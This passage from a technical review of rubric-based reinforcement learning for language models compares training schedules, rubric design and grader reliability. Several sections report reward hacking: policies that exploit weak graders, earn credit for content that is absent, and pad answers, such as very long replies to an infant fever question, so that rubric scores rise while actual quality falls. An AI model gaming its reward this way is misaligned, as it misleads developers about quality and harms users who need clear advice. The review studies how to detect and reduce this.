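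Both staged schedules averaged 48.3 across the eight individual tests, and the mixture averaged 47.8. A half-point difference between single training runs is weak evidence that stages work better. The order of the stages mainly affected which skills ended up strongest, and mathematics and chat each scored higher when trained last. Skills trained earlier also faded. Instruction following fell from 38.6 after its own stage to 36.7 after chat and mathematics, losing about a fifth of what the policy had gained.

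Creative writing scores depended heavily on whether chat or mathematics came last in training. On Creative Writing v3, Qwen3-4B scored 45.0 before training, 48.1 with chat last and 39.8 with mathematics last. Training on the mixture gave 43.6, also below the untrained model. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 43.5 before training, 46.8 with chat last and 35.4 with mathematics last. Both models' chat averages still rose under every schedule because the policies improved so much on a test of everyday requests, so the average alone doesn't show that some of these policies became worse at creative writing.

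Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the stages but alters the later updates. It records the main directions in which each finished stage changed the model's weights. It then shrinks the parts of later updates that go against those directions and slightly enlarges the parts that go along with them. The method also uses a grader that chooses, for each chat prompt, whether to judge the answer as a whole or against a rubric. Together, these two changes raised the overall average from 48.3 to 50.7. Either one alone gave about half the improvement, so better grading of chat answers helped about as much as protecting earlier skills.

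NVIDIA, working at a larger scale, reached a different conclusion about training in stages. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all tasks at once was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the company's earlier staged training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage with 21 environments, ranging from mathematics and code to safety and chat. Each environment is a set of tasks with its own way of scoring answers. Training on all 21 together gave stable gains, while training on one alone led to severe regressions on other benchmarks.

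Like the work of Huang and colleagues, this suggests that a narrow set of prompts is risky, but it points to a different remedy. The number of task types may explain the difference. With 21 environments in a single stage, no one objective is likely to dominate, and the policy keeps training on many skills. With only two or three, a conflict between any pair may matter more. NVIDIA's stage also relied on verifiable rewards, so its success doesn't establish that a mixture works equally well when a language model grades most of the answers.

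The order of training still matters when rewards are verifiable. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than a model trained on science alone. Transfer between domains was also uneven, since performance on puzzles improved much only with training on puzzles.

Averages can hide smaller conflicts too. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a policy trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The mixed-training policy did better on 16 problems, worse on 11, and the same on three. Mixed training helped overall but also changed which problems the model could solve.

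### Writing criteria for prompts a developer already has

A developer with a particular set of user requests may not be able to choose prompts to fit an existing rubric bank. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead have GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt without seeing a reference answer. A separate model looks for constraints that a program can check, such as a word count or a required phrase, and writes the code to check them. The rubric and code are written before training begins, so every rollout for a prompt is scored on the same criteria.

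The reward combines the rubric score $s_r$, the share of program checks passed $s_c$, and a grader's overall impression $s_g$, each between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

If a prompt has no checkable constraints, the formula omits $s_c$ and the denominator is $1+\alpha$. $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues expect answers to the same prompt to become more alike in overall quality, so the general impression will distinguish between them less well.

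The falling weight can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the best lighthouse story scores 0.9 on both the rubric and the overall judgement, but passes only one of two program checks because it is too long. A duller story scores 0.6 on both judgements and passes both checks. At the start of training, the better story earns 0.77 and the duller one 0.73. By the end, the better story earns 0.70 and the duller one 0.80. The same prompt would then train the policy to favor the duller story because it respects the length limit.

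The training set had about 13,000 prompts: 5,000 from a collection of instructions with explicit constraints, 5,000 from a collection of writing tasks, and 3,000 invented scenarios that call for a decision with incomplete information. The policy trained on all of them in one run. Weng and colleagues trained four starting models this way, and every model improved on all five main tests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model of Rubicon, they also tested the released Rubicon model under the same conditions.

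| Test | Base model | Rubicon | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 85.4 | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| IFBench | 35.9 | 33.7 | 39.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| WritingBench | 74.4 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Average | 60.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 |

This comparison independently confirms Rubicon's loss on IFEval. The two trained models are close on creative writing and Arena-Hard, and differ most clearly in following instructions. Weng and colleagues improved both writing and instruction following in a single mixed run, so a trade-off between the two is not inevitable.

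This comparison doesn't show that mixing is better than training in stages, because the prompts, rewards and training settings all differed, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. They also used more than twice as many prompts as Huang and colleagues. A controlled test with a smaller policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, suggests that the program checks explain part of the advantage. On the same prompts, training without the checks raised IFEval from 57.1 to 65.7, and adding them raised it to 69.2. WritingBench also rose slightly, from 58.4 to 59.3, so better attention to constraints did not make writing worse in that run.

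The program checks also made the rewards steadier. Weng and colleagues graded the same answers ten times for 100 prompts whose answers differed in how many constraints they met. An answer's advantage changed sign between gradings 18.6% of the time without the checks and 11.8% of the time with them. Developers who add constraint prompts to a mixture therefore have good reason to add programs that can score them.

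When a developer wants to cover a new kind of request, Rubicon's rubric bank may contain nothing suitable. Weng and colleagues' method needs only the prompt, but they still removed writing tasks that were too vague, too complex or badly formed, and discarded invented scenarios that a stock answer could satisfy. They selected prompts based on the text, whereas Rubicon filtered them using the base model's scores. Neither team tested how much its selection contributed.

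The mixture contained no dedicated mathematics or science prompts, but reasoning scores stayed about the same or rose. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 0.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and gained 0.6 on AIME 2024. GLM-4.7-Flash gained 7.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 2.6 on AIME 2024.

### Prompts with many constraints

A training set can also be fairly narrow and still teach something that carries over to other tasks. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe 1,000 training prompts written by experts, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Mehta and colleagues all work at Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the result. The prompts are mostly about office work and planning:

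| Type of task | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|
| Business writing | 39% |
| Scheduling | 22% |
| Sorting data into categories | 11% |
| Personal plans | 10% |
| Working with numbers | 7% |
| Creative writing | 6% |
| Extracting information | 4% |

Many of the constraints depend on one another or follow from something the user doesn't state. For example, one rule forbids assigning anyone with a religious dietary restriction to prepare pork. To follow it, a model has to use information about each employee when making the schedule. It can't learn to do this automatically, as it might learn to avoid commas.

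Experts tested frontier models on the prompts and adjusted the difficulty so that the models would sometimes succeed. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is much weaker than those models, but with so many criteria it could still earn partial credit on prompts that could easily have been useless for it otherwise. Before training, it met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts, though this average doesn't show how much its answers to a single prompt differed.

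A separate Surge AI project, which used a larger model and long tasks that require tools, gives more direct evidence about partial credit. With one pass-or-fail reward for the whole task, only 16.8% of the training tasks gave any signal. Scoring each criterion separately raised this to 82.7%. A prompt that looks far too hard may therefore become usable once partial success earns some reward.

Training used about 900 of the prompts. GPT-5-mini graded the responses, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The score on held-out prompts rose by 15.5 points to 73.4%, almost matching the 73.9% of an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times the size. The higher score partly reflects how well the policy learned the data set's style of task, since the training and held-out prompts share writers and format.

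Results on other benchmarks are more informative about transfer. Scores rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests multi-turn conversations. The largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt had only one turn. In one test, a user asked for replies of at most three sentences, then eight turns later asked for a full guide to photographing the Milky Way. The trained model kept to the limit in all four attempts, while the base model exceeded it every time.

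Another case concerns facts instead of instructions. Early in a conversation, the assistant says that the volcano Olympus Mons is on Mars, and the user later places it on Venus. The base model accepted the mistake every time, while the trained model corrected it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt, the median in their set, uses the same skill as keeping track of what was said many turns ago. That is plausible, but they have not tested it, and Surge AI chose which examples to publish.

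The evidence for transfer has other limits. Mehta and colleagues trained the policy only once and warn that the exact size of the gains is uncertain. They describe AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI says it helped Meta build that benchmark, so MultiChallenge is the more convincing test. They also credit expert authorship for much of the success, but did not train a second policy on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. Only about 60 of the 1,000 prompts were for creative writing, and none of the reported tests measured prose quality. Zhang and colleagues found that creative writing can decline while other scores rise, so a developer who used this set to train a general assistant would need to check the assistant's stories separately.

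## When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

A prompt can produce a wide spread of rubric scores and still train a model to give worse answers. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric lists ten facts about fever in infants. One answer explains when to call a doctor and little else, so it meets four criteria. Another covers eight of the ten facts over several pages but leaves the advice about calling a doctor until near the end. The grader correctly scores them 0.4 and 0.8. No criterion covers how quickly a reader can find the urgent advice, so GRPO reinforces the second answer, although most parents would be better off with the first.

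A short derivation shows when such an omission does harm. Let an answer's true quality be $u=r+h$, where $r$ is the rubric score and $h$ is the value, on the same scale, of everything the rubric leaves out. In a common idealized model, training turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into one proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, with a smaller $\beta$ for stronger training. At the start, average quality then changes in proportion to

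$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,u)=\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Cov}(r,h)$$

The first term, the variance, is the spread in scores. The second, the covariance, is negative if higher-scoring answers tend to be worse in ways the rubric ignores. If $h$ is 0.5 for the short fever answer and −0.1 for the long one, the variance is 0.04 and the covariance is −0.06, so training lowers quality. A filter for score spread measures only the variance. Unlike random grader error, a negative covariance does not average out over many groups.

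### Grader errors and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. The panel models come from three different companies, but OpenAI made both training graders as well as GPT-5.4. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both domains.

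Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also had models compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
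| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The medical policies showed a similar pattern on HealthBench. With the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. This drop erased about a fifth of the gain, though the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. With the strong grader, the score ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader at about the same rate as the smallest policy.

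A stronger grader greatly reduces the first problem, but it cannot remove the second, because the rubric is still incomplete even when the grader applies it correctly. When a panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

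Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher proportion of false claims, so errors seem to have increased mainly because the answers contained more claims.

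The verdicts without a rubric were not entirely neutral, because the judges had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Someone who wanted a thorough reference might choose differently, and no people compared the answers. The same policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the study's own medical prompts. The researchers trained each configuration once and did not change the rubric's balance to test whether it caused the decline.

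### Credit for content that is missing

*MetaRubric* uses the term "vacuous credit" for a grader error that is especially relevant to vague criteria. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says that guidelines differ between regions but gives no schedule and asks nothing, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

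To test how often graders give credit when the required content is missing, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version removed everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers without the required content, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When only the generic statements were removed, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the graders clearly responded much less to its removal than they should have.

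GRPO can favor the worse answer even when scores vary. If a rubric gives the same credit for asking where the patient is as for mentioning regional differences, the other criteria determine which answer gets the larger advantage, and that may well be the one with more generic advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 criteria that graders had wrongly marked as met into three patterns. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% the grader credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, and in 29% the grader accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion such as "recommends a scan and explains why" into two should prevent some errors of the first kind.

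*MetaRubric* addresses vacuous credit by having the grader give three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so if the stent answer gets 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, it gets no credit. Removing these checks lowered the result by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.6 on a dental X-ray test.

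The full method, which also revises criteria and weights during training, raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO reached 13.3 without any of these additions. A new policy trained from the start on the method's final rubric scored 9.0, below the policy trained with the original rubric. This suggests that criteria fitted to a policy late in training may work poorly for an untrained one.

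### Medicine fared worst and writing improved

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubrics tended to do more damage in less open-ended work, even though they might be expected to leave out more of what matters in open-ended work. It trained separate Qwen3-4B policies on medicine, science, dialogue and writing, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward and three random seeds per domain.

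The medical policy shows the problem most clearly. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for what the paper calls appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is measured with a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. One test message read only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which says that an emergency referral should not be too wordy or indirect.

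The researchers compared domains using 200 prompts from each and four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two models also made blind comparisons without a rubric. The percentages below exclude ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

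| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The open-ended domains did no worse than the others. Dialogue declined least, and writing improved on every measure. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a larger loss in medicine than in science.

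Whether answers got worse can depend heavily on the judge, as the science row shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 science pairs. Yet almost none of the answers it preferred passed its own check for needless material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

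An experiment before training helps explain the pattern. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts per domain and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but did not reliably raise it in writing or science. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised it by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science.

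Writing rubrics therefore rewarded extra material almost as much as medical ones did, and the study does not establish why writing still improved. It may have improved because extra detail suits an essay or a story more often than it suits advice to a worried parent. Science prompts also had only 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32 positive ones, so the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

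The result for writing is also only partly reassuring, because none of the four general criteria covers voice or originality, which a writing rubric is especially likely to omit. If a policy's stories became more focused and followed the request more closely but all started to sound the same, its score on this test would still rise.

### How much adding up the criteria contributes

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for one serious failure with several easy successes. In the medical editing experiment, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item raised it by 7.3.

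The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a group $g$ earns

$$\Big(\sum_{i\in g}|w_i|\Big)\times\prod_{i\in g}q_i$$

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric grouped two criteria, naming the dose and explaining why the first dose is partial, and gave credit only to answers that met both. Answer C, which gives the dose but no explanation, would drop from 5 points to 0, while Answer B would keep all 14. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

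The next table gives the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds for the trained policies.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Case-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
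| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Adding one criterion, for answering what the user asked, staying in scope and suiting the user, recovered 8.2. Both explanations therefore have some support. The added criterion closely matches what the test measures, so part of its gain is to be expected. The gain still shows that a developer who can name the missing quality can recover some of it.

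Asking the grader for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric in medicine and is much simpler. In science, it recovered little of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Halving the maximum length barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

Stricter grouping of criteria can also remove the differences in reward that GRPO needs. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single yes-or-no judgement, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of rollout groups. A developer has to combine enough criteria to stop easy points from hiding a serious failure, but not so many that most answers tie.

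### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made those shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. The grader scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that GRPO doesn't compare answers scored on different criteria.

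On average, removing criteria at random only shrinks the differences between rollouts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation largely cancels that effect. But the removal also changes how steady the signal is. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy should therefore learn a broad improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

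GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded their answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same policy kept rising to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, Claude's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria dropped. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, it averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with half the criteria dropped.

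Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria missing, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak scores on HealthBench-Hard were close, at 31.5% and 31.2%, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. With 60% of the criteria missing, the average score late in training was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Each condition had one run.

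Deciding when to stop training normally requires an independent grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need one. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores in all four main runs. Because the gap depends on the rubric, it is unlikely to reveal a quality that the rubric omits. Dropout has the same limitation, since every random subset of an incomplete rubric is also incomplete.

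The same experiments also cast doubt on favoring criteria because rollouts score differently on them. POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight, averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard late in training, compared with 28.2% for the unmodified rubric. Its best score was about the same as ordinary training's. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R increases the optimization pressure on criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Tyagi and colleagues had reported faster learning with POW3R on their own tests. Both results could be right if the method speeds up useful learning at first and exploitation later.

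### Criteria taken from the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that missing criteria matter most among answers that already score well. Under the idealized policy proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ with $\beta=0.2$, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.9, relative to one with 0.5, by about seven. As training gets stronger (smaller $\beta$), the highest-scoring answers dominate, so it matters more whether the reward ranks them correctly. In the paper's calculations, a reward that reverses the order of the best answers eventually ruins the policy, while one that ranks only the top tenth correctly does nearly as well as a perfect reward at moderate training strengths.

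The theory assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore does not cover the fever case, in which a rubric can score a padded answer above a better short one at any level of quality. It still explains why a rubric that separates bad answers from decent ones may fail later in training.

To find better criteria, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers to the same prompt and add to the rubric whatever distinguished them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model.

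| Source of the criteria | General prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from a very good model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four varied pairs from very good models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better and more varied examples helped in every domain. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the rubric writer and the judge so that the two would have the same preferences. This makes rubrics easier to compare but doesn't show whether a different reader would see the improvement. The medical policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, but about three quarters of that benchmark's weight is for including something, so it could miss some of the harm from padding.

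The method requires prompts whose strong answers differ in ways that users care about. If two excellent answers to a factual question differ only in layout, a model told to find a distinction may make layout a criterion.

### Rejecting a prompt because of what its rubric omits

A prompt's rubric should give better answers higher scores as well as produce a spread of scores, and a developer can check this before training. One test is to delete the most important part of a good answer, such as the advice about when to call a doctor in an answer to the fever prompt, and see whether the reward falls. Another is to add needless material, such as a page on types of thermometer, and see whether the reward rises. If the reward barely falls after the deletion or clearly rises after the addition, the prompt is unsuitable with its present rubric, however widely its scores vary.

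A more direct test is to have people, or several models from different companies, compare the policy's high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts without seeing the rubric. If they often prefer the low-scoring ones, $\operatorname{Cov}(r,u)$ is probably negative and training on the prompt is likely to do harm. Different readers should make these comparisons if possible, because two models judged the same science answers so differently.

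A prompt that fails the test can sometimes still be used. If the missing quality is easy to state, the developer can add a criterion such as "gives the urgent advice first", or ask for that quality in the prompt. If a grader can't judge the quality reliably from one answer, as with the lighthouse keeper's voice, comparing two answers may work better. If nobody can say what is missing, or the grader can't recognise it even by comparing answers, the developer has good reason to reject the prompt.

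This judgement applies to a prompt together with its rubric, not to a whole domain. The results give no reason to exclude creative writing in general, because writing improved, while medicine, which had more factual criteria, declined most.

None of these five studies varied the prompts while keeping the rubrics and the rest of the method the same, and then tested the policies on the same questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one training method in four domains, but the rubrics changed with the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used two sets of general prompts, but tested each on different questions. *MetaRubric* added prompts with one fact changed, but kept them in every ablation, so their effect is unknown. Kim and colleagues came closer by adding constraints to ordinary requests, but each constraint added new criteria to the rubric, and they did not test for qualities that the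 rubrics left out.

A direct test would be to train one policy on prompts that pass these checks and another on an equal number of random prompts from the same domain, using the same rubric writer and grader for both. People would then compare the two policies' answers to the same questions without seeing any rubric.
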